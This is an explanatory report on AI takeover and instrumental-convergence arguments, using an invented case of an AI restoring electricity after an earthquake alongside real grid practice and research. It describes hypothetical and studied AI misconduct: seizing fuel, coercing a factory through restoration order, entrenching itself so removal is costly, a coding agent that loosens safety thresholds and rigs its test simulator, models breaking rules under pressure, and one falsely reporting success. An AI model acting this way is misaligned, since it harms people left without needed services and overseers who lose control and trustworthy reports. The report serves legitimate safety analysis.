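# How an AI Told to Restore Electricity Could Take Control of Resources and People

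## The scenario and how electricity is restored after a collapse

Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have argued that an AI system with a harmless task may still try to gain resources and control, because these make almost any task easier. Restoring electricity after a disaster is a good test case for this argument. The task is worth doing, and the people who set it are in a hurry. Whoever does it must use other people's fuel and machines and decide who gets electricity while it cannot yet reach everyone. No AI system has ever taken over a region in this way.

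In this invented case, an earthquake has knocked out the grid of a coastal region of four million people, wrecked two power plants and closed the main road in. The port has enough diesel for nine days, and the region has perhaps a fifth of the repair crews it needs. The government connects an AI system to the grid control room, the fuel inventory and the crews' work orders, and tells it to restore electricity before anything else. The system does this well. On the second day it requests the diesel that a bus company is using to evacuate villages, because the fuel would help restart a power plant. On the fourth day it asks to give crews orders directly, without the signature of a county engineer who can't be on duty around the clock. Both requests are sensible, and the government grants them. In the third week a factory refuses to give up its generators, and the system moves the factory's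 district to the bottom of the restoration list. An official wants to remove the system but learns that doing so would keep 300,000 people without power for four more days, and lets it continue.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls, so a plant that has shut down in a general blackout usually cannot restart by itself. If a neighbouring grid is still working, operators can bring in electricity from it and restore their own grid from the border inwards. This is the most effective method where it is available, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017). Otherwise, operators carry out what engineers call a black start, using the few plants that can start without outside electricity, many of them hydroelectric.

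Spain and Portugal needed both methods on the same day. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the two countries' mainland grids collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Ten minutes later, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), used the line from France to re-energize a substation at Hernani, near the border. According to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, the link to Morocco followed at 13:04, and several Spanish hydroelectric plants had made black starts by about 13:30. Portugal began with black starts alone, at two plants, but the early attempts failed and the plants started only at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain sped up the work from 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand.

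That is eighteen and a half hours under fairly favorable conditions. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose caused the collapse. The invented earthquake would topple towers and burn out transformers across a region, adding weeks of repair to the same procedure.

Once a first plant is running, operators build outwards from it. PJM (2026), which coordinates the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States, sets out the order in its restoration manual. Operators assess the damage, then start the black-start plants, each of which becomes the centre of a small separate grid called an island. They energise paths to other power plants, nuclear stations and important gas facilities, then restore power to critical loads, the users with priority. Next, they match the islands' frequency and voltage, join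 them into larger ones, and finally connect to grids outside the region. A long 500-kilovolt line with little demand at the far end pushes voltage up, so operators need enough generation and demand already connected before they switch it on.

Supply has to match demand at every moment, because the wires store almost no energy. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency. When demand exceeds supply, the generators, which turn in step, slow down. If they slow too far, protective equipment disconnects them, which puts even more load on the remaining plants. Connecting one more town can cause another blackout on an island with a single plant, though it would make no visible difference on a continental grid. PJM's operators therefore hold frequency between 59.75 and 61.0 hertz during a restoration (the normal value in North America is 60), raise it slightly above 60 before connecting customers,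 and add them in small blocks.

In an exercise from PJM's operator course *System Restoration* (2025), an island has 1,500 megawatts of generating capacity running, serves 1,200 megawatts of demand and sits at 59.9 hertz. Trainees must decide whether to connect another 75 megawatts at once, roughly the demand of tens of thousands of homes. The generators have 5% droop, which means that a 5% fall in frequency, or 3 hertz, would take them from no output to full output. Seventy-five megawatts is a twentieth of their capacity, so connecting it would lower the frequency by a twentieth of 3 hertz, or 0.15 hertz. That would leave the island at 59.75 hertz, the very bottom of the permitted band. A careful operator would raise the frequency first or connect a smaller block, so part of the town would have to wait even though the island has 300 megawatts to spare on paper.

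If frequency still falls too far, operators disconnect some customers again to keep power on for the rest, a step called load shedding. PJM's rule of thumb for a small island is that shedding 6% of demand raises frequency by 1 hertz. In another exercise from the same course, 900 megawatts of demand are connected and frequency is at 59.48 hertz and falling. By the rule of thumb, returning to 60 hertz means disconnecting about 28 megawatts, or more if frequency keeps falling before the operator acts. Automatic relays can shed load faster than people can, but they can't fix every fault. In Spain and Portugal, they operated but did not stop the collapse, because the problem was excessive voltage.

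### Who waits

Rationing therefore begins with the first megawatt. According to the National Academies' committee, providers "ration available supply" while generators return, and low-priority users may stay off. The first electricity goes to other power plants and to the pumping stations that keep gas flowing to gas-fired plants. Hospitals and similar users come next, along with repairs that reconnect the most customers per job. Under PJM's manual, a neighbouring area's request for start-up electricity ranks above reconnecting more of PJM's own customers. Nuclear stations should get outside electricity within four hours for safe shutdown, although they normally will not help supply customers during the restoration.

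PJM's operators reconnect some customers early to stabilise a generator, regardless of those customers' needs, because a generator runs unsteadily when it supplies too little demand. Demand that operators can disconnect by hand within ten minutes qualifies as reserve, so these customers also count towards the island's safety margin.

The North American reliability standard for black starts, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, requires grid operators to have a plan for restoring the grid to the point where the need to control frequency or voltage no longer drives the choice of the next load. Before that point, physics severely limits which loads operators can connect next, though rarely to just one, since several districts might steady the same generator equally well. After it, operators are choosing which people get power next, and technical constraints do much less to settle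 the order.

Even when a restoration is quick and well run, some places get power back before others, in an order nobody voted on. By about five in the afternoon of 28 April, Red Eléctrica had restored supply to parts of ten Spanish regions, including La Rioja and Extremadura. Parts of Madrid followed about an hour later. This order probably depended on where the live lines and restarted plants were, rather than on favouritism. But somebody has to carry out such an order and, in a longer emergency, justify it to the people reconnected last.

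The people who restore the grid have unusual authority during the work. PJM may direct its members' operations as far as an emergency requires, and the members must comply. Its operators allocate generation according to the connected area's capabilities and needs, regardless of who owns the plants, and they do so without an energy market until restoration is well advanced. They use their professional judgement where conditions differ from those that planners studied, but they must follow some rules, including rules on cutting demand. If they must cut demand to maintain frequency, each area takes a share proportional to its connected demand, so areas with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 megawatts take a sixth, a third and a half of the cut. If a line is overloaded, they instead cut demand wherever that will best relieve it.

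When equipment is damaged, restoring power also requires work outside the control room. American utilities lend each other crews, sometimes from thousands of miles away. The US Air Force flew repair trucks from California to New York after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, and the Department of Energy has waived limits on drivers' hours so that equipment would arrive sooner. Crews have also lost time because they could not reach damaged sites, and the National Academies' committee wanted formal arrangements with the police to let them in. Human restorers already ask for fuel, vehicles, exemptions and rights of entry, so the invented AI system's requests on its second and fourth days would not look strange to anyone in the trade.

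### Why resources and control help with almost any goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as an AI system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. The invented system fits this definition because it plans, orders and adjusts, whereas a program that only forecasts demand barely fits it.

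The system's designers care about patients on ventilators, warm houses and food that does not spoil, but they give the system an objective it can measure, such as megawatts restored. This stand-in is called a proxy objective. To achieve it, the system will pursue instrumental goals, which are useful steps that it need not value for their own sake. Grid restoration involves many of these. For example, a gas pumping station gets power before the hospital because plants that burn gas will later supply the hospital and much else.

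The argument about AI takes this ordinary pattern and asks which instrumental goals would turn up whatever the final goal was. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, listed the tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design:

- to model their own operation and improve themselves;
- to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which score every outcome with a number;
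- to approximate rational economic behaviour;
- to protect the utility function from modification, and the measurement of success from corruption;
- to protect themselves from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might be able to prevent them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) illustrated them with a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so its own scoring gives it a reason to prevent that. He was thinking of very general resources, namely space, time, free energy and matter.

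Years later, Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the point about resources to a conditional. If the goal is good chess, and more resources lead to better chess, then the player should try to get more resources. With electricity in place of chess, this describes the second day of the invented case quite well. The reasoning can fail when more resources don't help achieve the goal. By this argument, a system that already has more diesel than its working plants can burn gains nothing by taking the buses' share.

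The name now in use, instrumental convergence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the thesis that some instrumental values make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. It discusses five categories of these values: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, without having a drive to do so. Similarly, an AI system could ask for diesel because it is useful to its plan, without being greedy.

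Bostrom's thesis was mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, and he qualified it. He allowed that agents without easy ways to gain resources may often find it not worth the effort, and that the presence of rivals complicates the analysis. He also held that one can predict an agent's instrumental values but not the particular actions that follow from them. But he did not think a modest goal removes the problem. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after the last one to recheck its count, as long as checking did not interfere with anything else it valued. Similarly, an AI told to restore electricity could hold on to fuel and crews after the power returned, for as long as the grid might fail again.

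In this report, "power" means an agent's ability to reach a wide range of outcomes, whether through resources, authority or options it has kept open, and "electricity" refers to the electrical kind. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power beyond what the people in charge intended. Tarsney observes that the concept plays little explicit part in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, and that later writers made it central. Gallow and Thorstad doubt that the case for convergent power-seeking has been made. After analyzing the claim formally, Tarsney concludes that it contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A recovery system that controls one region's fuel and crews is some way short of that, at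 least at the start.

### Five claims and two versions

For the invented case to end with an AI system in control of a region and its people, five claims have to be true.

1. The recovery goal omits things that people need. The evacuation buses appear nowhere in a count of megawatts.
2. More resources and more authority serve the goal, including more than the government meant the system to have.
3. Authority does pass to the system, in practice if not in law, so that its decisions take effect without a person who could realistically refuse them.
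4. People come under coercion. They comply because of threats or force, or because the system withholds something they need, as with the factory's district.
5. Nobody stops it in time, either because nobody sees the need or because stopping has become too costly.

The whole chain is much less likely to be true than any single claim in it. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole would have a chance of about 33%; at 50% each, about 3%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and some of the claims are much more doubtful than others. Current restoration practice gives some support to the claim that fuel and authority serve the goal. It gives less support to the claim that nobody would stop the system, because emergency authority over a grid has a planned end. PJM's manual closes the process with a return to normal operation, when economic dispatch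 and market prices resume.

The five claims can also come true in two different ways. In the first, the AI seeks power. It works out that diesel, crews and freedom from interruption raise its score, and it acts to get and keep them against the wishes of the people in charge. Omohundro and Bostrom had this version in mind, and it depends on the system's goals and abilities. In the second, people give the AI power. Utilities already use AI for parts of their work, and a government whose grid has collapsed has good reason to give a capable system the authority a human restorer would have had, then a little more when it does well. This can happen without a hidden plan or an especially advanced system, as long as officials are tired, early results are good, and going back to the old way keeps getting harder.

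The request for the buses' diesel fits either version, as does nearly everything else in the first fortnight, when the government is approving the system's requests. But if the government refuses the diesel, a power-seeking system looks for another way to get it, while a system that people have merely handed power does without it.

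## Write down the recovery goal and find what it leaves out

"Restore electricity before anything else" is an instruction for people. The proxy objective used in its place gives no value to anything it does not measure. Engineers have already written such objectives for experimental restoration software, so analysts can check real examples for omissions.

### A published recovery goal

Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, use OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 to restore simulated feeders, the local networks that carry electricity from a substation to streets and buildings. Their three test systems have 33, 69 and 118 buses, the points where lines meet and users connect. In each scenario some lines have failed, and the system gets 10 or 15 steps to reconnect as much as it can. The main measure of success is weighted restored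 load:

> L = sum of P × w over all reconnected buses

P is the demand at a bus and w is its priority weight. In a made-up example, a 2-megawatt hospital with a weight of 5 adds 10 to the total, and a 4-megawatt shopping street with a weight of 1 adds 4.

At each step the system may do one of four things: reconnect a user that a live line already reaches, repair a failed line, close a normally open switch to create another route, or start a local generator. Ordinary software lists the actions that the grid currently allows and ranks them by a score:

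> S = 0.40 O + 0.25 U + 0.35 C

O is the demand that the action restores immediately, multiplied by its priority weight. U is the demand that the action newly brings within reach of a live line, even if nobody gets electricity yet. C is 1 if the action restores a critical load and 0 if it doesn't. The system uses GPT-5.4 only after this ranking. The model drafts four to six plans from the shortlisted actions, a simulation tests each plan for bad voltages and overloaded lines, and the model chooses one. The system carries out the first action of that plan and then starts over.

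Suppose a clinic needs 0.1 megawatts and has a weight of 5. Reconnecting it scores 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35, or 0.55. A factory that needs 0.8 megawatts and has a weight of 1 scores 0.32, so the clinic goes first. But the order depends on the unit, because O and U are amounts of load while C is a 1 with no unit. In kilowatts, the clinic scores 200.35 and the factory scores 320, so the factory goes first. Chowdhury and Li use the score only to rank actions within a step, but changing the unit changes that ranking. Whoever writes such a goal can therefore move clinics down the order without changing any weights.

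The U term rewards access, so in the same example a switch that restores nobody but brings 2.4 megawatts within reach scores 0.60 and ranks above the clinic. Human operators reason the same way when they energise a path to a power plant before they reconnect a town. Omohundro and Bostrom expected a capable system to work out that access is useful, but here the engineers wrote an instrumental goal into the score by hand. Inside the simulation, only lines, switches and generators can bring more load within reach. In the invented region, diesel and crews could do it too, but this system can't pursue them because none of its four permitted actions lets it request them.

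Chowdhury and Li generated 250 scenarios for each test system. They used 200 to train two rival methods that learn by trial and error, 25 to tune those methods, and 25 to compare all the methods. The table gives the weighted restored load for three of the methods. The main version uses five GPT-5.4 agents with separate jobs, and a second version uses a single agent. The third method is a tree search, which tries sequences of actions in simulation without a language model.

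| Test system | Steps | Five agents | Single agent | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 10 | 2.82 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| 33 buses | 15 | 4.10 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| 69 buses | 10 | 3.20 | 2.38 | 3.01 |
| 69 buses | 15 | 4.28 | 3.51 | 4.01 |
| 118 buses | 10 | 3.23 | 2.26 | 2.47 |
| 118 buses | 15 | 4.63 | 3.32 | 4.47 |

The five agents came first in all six settings, but they beat the tree search by only 3 to 7% in five of them. Chowdhury and Li give no margins of error, so some of those leads may be noise. The trial-and-error methods did worse than both. Results from one of them show how a weighted sum can mislead. With 15 steps instead of 10 on the 69-bus system, its weighted restored load rose from 2.39 to 2.75, but the critical load it restored fell from 0.46 to 0.28, even though the weights should protect critical users.

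The formulas also have no term for fuel, for how long a user has waited, or for whether people depend on something that does not run off the grid. Starting a generator takes one step, the same as repairing a line or closing a switch. These omissions do no harm in a simulation that contains only what the formulas cover.

*Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system of this kind, built to restore the sensors that let operators see the state of the grid. It maximises the number of buses that operators can observe and divides the available repairs among zones by a score that combines each zone's importance (whether it contains a hospital, for example) with how much of it operators still cannot observe. A human approves each step. Again, the objective consists of a measurable quantity and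 some weights, and it counts only things inside the grid.

### Where a hundred units of fuel go

In another invented case, officials have 100 units of fuel a day. Hospitals need 20 units for their backup generators, and the waterworks needs 15 for its pumps. The officials would give both what they need and send the other 65 to the power plants that supply the grid. Suppose each unit burned at a plant serves one unit of demand. Let g, h and w be the fuel sent to the grid, the hospitals and the waterworks. Giving the hospitals or the waterworks more fuel than they need earns no points.

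| What the system maximises | Grid | Hospitals | Water | Score | Score of the officials' split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| g + 3h | 80 | 20 | 0 | 140 | 125 |
| g + 3h + 2w | 65 | 20 | 15 | 155 | 155 |

A system that counts only grid load sends everything to the power plants. The hospitals' generators also make electricity, but it isn't grid load, so it adds nothing to the score. When the officials notice this and give hospitals a weight of 3, the hospitals get their 20 units. The waterworks still gets none, because moving 15 units to the pumps would lower the score by 15 points and add nothing to it. Raising the hospitals' weight to 30 would not help the waterworks. It might not help the hospitals much either, since they can't do much of their work without water.

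Only a term for water fixes the problem, and its weight has to be right. The system compares what each unit earns at the waterworks with the one point it would earn at a power plant, so a weight of 0.9 gives the waterworks nothing and a weight of 1.1 gives it all 15 units. The officials could avoid guessing at weights by setting minimums of 20 units for hospitals and 15 for water, with the rest going to the grid. They would still have to know which services need a minimum. If the evacuation buses need 5 units a day, even the third objective gives them none.

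The example somewhat exaggerates the conflict between restoring grid load and meeting a hospital's needs, because once the grid reaches the hospital, its generators no longer need fuel. The omission matters in the days before that, when fuel is scarcest.

### When an omission does unlimited harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of what happens to the water. In their model, people value L features of the world, but the objective they give a machine includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. People always prefer more of every feature, but resources are limited, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each feature has a minimum value.

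If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every feature that the objective leaves out ends at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature that does count, and score higher, so it would not have finished. In the fuel example, L is 3, J is first 1 and then 2, and the floor for water is zero.

A floor may be tolerable, so this does not yet prove a disaster. For the harm to grow without limit, two more conditions must hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must make it either impossible or bad for people. Diminishing returns ensure this if benefits and resource use each add up across features, each further unit of a feature uses at least some minimum of resources, and the benefit of that unit relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero. Second, at least one omitted feature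 must be able to fall far enough. Then for any level of wellbeing, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation leaves people below that level, whichever J features the designer chose.

In an invented example, electricity (e) and water (w) are measured in units above or below normal, and the harm from each doubles with every unit it falls, so total harm is 2^(−e) + 2^(−w). Electricity starts 3 below normal and water starts 3 above, so the harm is about 8. Moving three units of resources from water to electricity brings both to normal and cuts the harm to 2. Moving another three raises it back to about 8, and three more raise it to about 64. A system that counts only electricity reports the same progress each time. Officials who judged it by the first move would have good reason to trust it, because that move did reduce the harm.

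While the first lines are coming back after a blackout, restoring the grid may help nearly everything people care about, because electricity runs other services such as water pumps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that more of any feature always makes the rest harder to provide therefore fits this period badly. Restoring power conflicts more with other needs when a scarce input such as diesel, crews or road access could serve either the next district or something off the grid.

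The paper also examines two remedies. Designers could make the machine leave unchanged every feature that its objective doesn't mention. Any gain on the objective would then be a real gain, but the machine would have to protect many things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people could check the state of the world at regular intervals and then replace the objective or switch the machine off. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and people choose the features that currently give the most value for the resources they use. Progress on such an objective is real progress only near the current state, so people must choose again before conditions change too much.

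If the officials who forgot water updated the objective daily, they would lose one day of pumping and correct the mistake that evening. But if the reservoirs hold only twelve hours' supply, a daily review comes too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the machine to change the world slowly enough for people to react. They also require that it not hinder people from changing its objective, which is a strong assumption in a long emergency.

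### How much a designer would have to write down

In the fuel example, the officials could repair the goal because they saw what was missing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply for an objective to be safe from the start. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, however the system brings them about. This category includes weighted restored load but not an objective that rewards a system for acting as a human dispatcher would.

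They compare two extremes. A system that knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes does little good, but it also lacks the skill to do much damage. A superbly capable system with an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective and leaves little that people value. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. Their first theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about what people want:

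> information ≥ D / p

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. A capable agent's chance of bringing about an outcome varies with the circumstances, and p is the average chance for the most reachable outcome. The designer has to divide by p because identifying one safe outcome is not enough. A recovery that depends on the northern line is impossible if the earthquake has destroyed that line, so the designer needs other safe outcomes to fall back on, roughly 1/p of them.

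The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best plan, and that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about that environment. It also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is achievable, and that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. The last assumption is false of people, who can judge thousands of cases by one principle. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into known groups, where outcomes in the same group are equally good. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching the most reachable group.

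How demanding this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger quantities, because specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

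They also argue that grouping outcomes would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach. This is the most doubtful step in the argument, because "the taps run, the hospitals are open and nobody is under threat" describes an enormous group of outcomes, and a capable system could probably reach one of them after most earthquakes. If people's values divided the world into a few large groups like that, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The theorems do not establish whether people's values work this way.

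The third theorem, which concerns weaker systems, assumes that some of the harmless default policies are better than others. However little information the objective contains, there is then some objective and some level of optimisation pressure at which the system does better than one that knows nothing. The system stays close to the default policies and leans only slightly towards whatever scores well. It gets some benefit from the objective without reaching the strange outcomes where a high score no longer means a good result. Developers do something similar when they keep a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop the training early. The theorem proves that a safe level of pressure exists, but a utility cannot use it to work out what that level is.

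Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a utility whose coding agent maintains the software that runs its electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid works as before. If it acts at random, little happens, because getting even one code change accepted takes skill. But suppose a highly capable agent maximises a score based on having few outages and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and protective equipment shuts something down, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. It also alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The grid then looks more reliable than ever but is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

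The utility could forbid changes to thresholds and to the simulator. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Patching a failure after it occurs works well if it first causes limited harm, such as a day without tap water, but badly if the first sign of it is a regional collapse.

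They prove their results for objectives that stay fixed, and they expect better outcomes from a system that keeps learning what its designers want. They leave open whether the theorems apply to a model that has finished training, since such a model does not explicitly maximise anything when in use, although it may behave as if it did.

### Whether language models fill the gaps

The machine in these models has no information about water unless its objective mentions it. Language models, however, have been trained on a great deal of writing about hospitals, epidemics and disasters. An official who tells one to restore electricity before anything else might reasonably expect it to understand that nobody wants the water pumps to stop. If the official is right, the system would keep the pumps running even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

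AI models often miss unstated requirements even in much smaller requests. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user never mentioned. In one task, the user asks the model to connect a colleague's earphones so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The model also has to switch the sound to mono and centre the balance, or one listener will miss part of it. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. On tasks that risked irreversible damage, such as deleting files that have no backup, the best result was 50%.

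These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and the models could not ask the user questions. The leading models of that time are also several releases old. But the models often failed because they acted without first looking for information that was available to them, and that would still matter in a control room.

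Even a model that knows about a need may not act on it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with freely available weights in simulated workplaces, on tasks they could finish only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In half of these runs, the researchers also told the model to see the task through and sent it back to work, up to six times, whenever it stopped early.

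| Where the rule stood | Broken without pressure to finish | Broken with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Ignorance of the rules explains very little of this. When models under pressure broke a rule in a document, they had already been shown the rule in 98.3% of cases. In a sample that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the model had written the rule in its reasoning before acting 89% of the time. The usual justification was the user's goal. In one task, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Google's Gemma 4 12B stopped twice, then paid the money through a procedure meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the model kept refusing to pay through all six reminders.

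Telling an AI to restore electricity "before anything else" pressures it to finish, and a regional water plan kept in a file is much like a rule in an internal document. In tests by Lee and colleagues, half of the violations that pressure added came before any reminder, so the opening instruction was enough to produce them. But under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke documented rules in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in only 1.0%, so a government that chose its model well might see very few violations. The study tested none of the leading proprietary models.

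An earlier study, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between judgement and action. It put 12 models under pressure to meet a performance target in 40 scenarios. Models often judged their own behaviour unethical when they were shown it afterwards.

The surrounding software can also make a model's understanding irrelevant. In Chowdhury and Li's system, a formula ranks the possible actions first, and GPT-5.4 sees and plans with only those on the shortlist. Even if the model could predict a cholera outbreak, it couldn't send fuel to a water pump unless that action was on the list. Giving the model more freedom can cause other problems. When Arka and colleagues removed the planning tools from their sensor system and prompted the model for a restoration, it switched on every failed sensor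 at once, ignoring the shortage of crews, and reported success. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and now very old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

The reply therefore counts somewhat against the idea of an AI that considers only megawatts. It gives less assurance about what a model will do once it has detected that water and electricity supplies need the same diesel. Officials can make a model considerably more likely to protect the waterworks, hospitals and buses by naming them in the instruction, since every model that Lee and colleagues tested kept a rule more often when the user stated it. Even then, under pressure to finish, the models broke the stated rule in about one run in twelve.

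## Test whether seizing fuel and equipment serves the goal

If the recovery goal leaves out the evacuation buses, the system has no reason to spare their diesel. Whether it has a reason to take the diesel still depends on how much the fuel would add to the score and on what the system would gain or lose by taking it instead of asking.

### Electricity that feeds its own fuel supply

Unlike most things needed to restore power, energy takes energy to produce. A reel of cable is used up repairing one line, but electricity sent to a gas compressor brings fuel to a power plant, which can then supply both the compressor and a town. But if the compressor loses electricity, the plant produces less, and operators have to disconnect more users.

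In February 2021, extreme cold disabled generators in Texas. Early on 15 February, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. The cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by staff from FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. More than 4.5 million people lost electricity. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages.

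Utilities had unknowingly cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied the power plants. The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021) explains that cheap electricity had led gas companies to install electric compressors instead of gas-driven ones. Oncor, the utility that serves the state's most productive gas basin, had only 35 gas facilities on its list of sites to keep connected. Companies had to fill in a form to get their sites listed, and some large ones did not know the form existed. UT Austin's *New Data on February Texas Blackouts Reveals Unprecedented Impact* counted 67 electricity meters in the generators' fuel supply chain that were enrolled in a voluntary programme for cutting demand in emergencies. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and then cut electricity to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

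The loop made the disaster worse, but it did not cause most of it. According to FERC and NERC, cold and ice caused 58% of the fall in gas production and loss of electricity caused 23.5%. Storm damage to power lines accounts for part of that 23.5%, and investigators could not work out how much came from the deliberate cuts. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or reduced output before those cuts began. Problems with gas supply caused 27.3% of all generator failures, and multiplying that by the 23.5% suggests that the loop caused very roughly 6% of them. Christi Craddick, who chaired the state's oil and gas regulator, told legislators that gas producers would have avoided any problems with frozen equipment if they had kept their electricity, but the timing of the failures makes that hard to believe.

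Still, anyone competent at restoring power would protect the gas sites. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the inquiry's preliminary summary, recommended that operators identify critical gas sites, exempt them from deliberate power cuts and stop counting on them to reduce demand in emergencies. An AI system that prioritized power for a gas compressor over a residential street would be following this advice.

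### The system's own computers

The computers that run the AI system can be part of this loop too. Suppose they need 2 megawatts, and crews reconnect 60 megawatts of demand a day with the system's help but only 40 without it. Powering the computers then restores an extra 20 megawatts of demand a day. Suppose also that a small island can carry either the computers or a 2-megawatt hospital, and the score counts weighted load at the deadline. To come first, the hospital needs a weight above 10 if the deadline is one day away, and above 100 if it is ten days away.

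So the system has a reason to rank its own computers as a critical load, even if it has no wish to survive. Officials might well agree, since a control room full of people also needs electricity. A request for 2 megawatts would be ordinary, but a request for 20, or for a private stock of diesel, would need some other explanation. If the computers are in a data centre outside the region, they need local electricity only for the communication links.

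Because the AI needs electricity to run, people can also restrain it by limiting its supply. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) lists caps on electricity and computing among the penalties that might deter an AI from stealing. An AI that foresaw such a cap would have another reason to want a power supply that officials could not cut off, which is close to resisting shutdown.

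### What one unit becomes in ten days

In an invented example, each unit of fuel that the system puts into restarting gas supply returns 1.2 units the next day. The system can put those back in, so after n days one unit has become:

> 1.2^n units

One unit of fuel grows to 1.44 units after two days and about 6.2 after ten. If the score counts the fuel available for electricity at the deadline, ten units seized now add about 14 when the deadline is two days away and about 62 when it is ten days away. The further away the deadline, the more the AI gains by seizing fuel early, because fuel seized later has less time to grow.

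By the same arithmetic, every unit burned to heat homes on the first day means 6.2 fewer units on the tenth, so a system whose goal counts only the tenth day supplies no customers until then. Human operators also supply power plants before towns, but they don't leave a region dark for nine days to improve the final figure, because they care about those nine days too.

On a real grid the growth would stop fairly soon, because there are only so many idle wells and compressors to restart. Suppose the officials already have 100 units in the loop and the grid can use at most 320 a day. With their own fuel they pass 320 on the seventh day. If they add ten seized units, they pass it on the sixth. If the goal is only to have the grid fully supplied on the tenth day, seizure achieves nothing, because the officials' own fuel could have grown to 619 units by then.

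A fixed target completely removes the incentive to take extra fuel only if the system is certain of reaching that target. Otherwise, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it could have reason to take more as insurance. But if the existing plan has a 99% chance of success, extra fuel can add at most one percentage point, so even a modest downside to taking it would outweigh the benefit.

### A model of an agent that takes what it doesn't care about

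*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument about resources into a mathematical model. The model divides the world into regions, each in some state. The agent owns a pool of resources and at each step assigns some of them to regions. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent gives each region's final state a score and chooses the feasible plan with the highest total.

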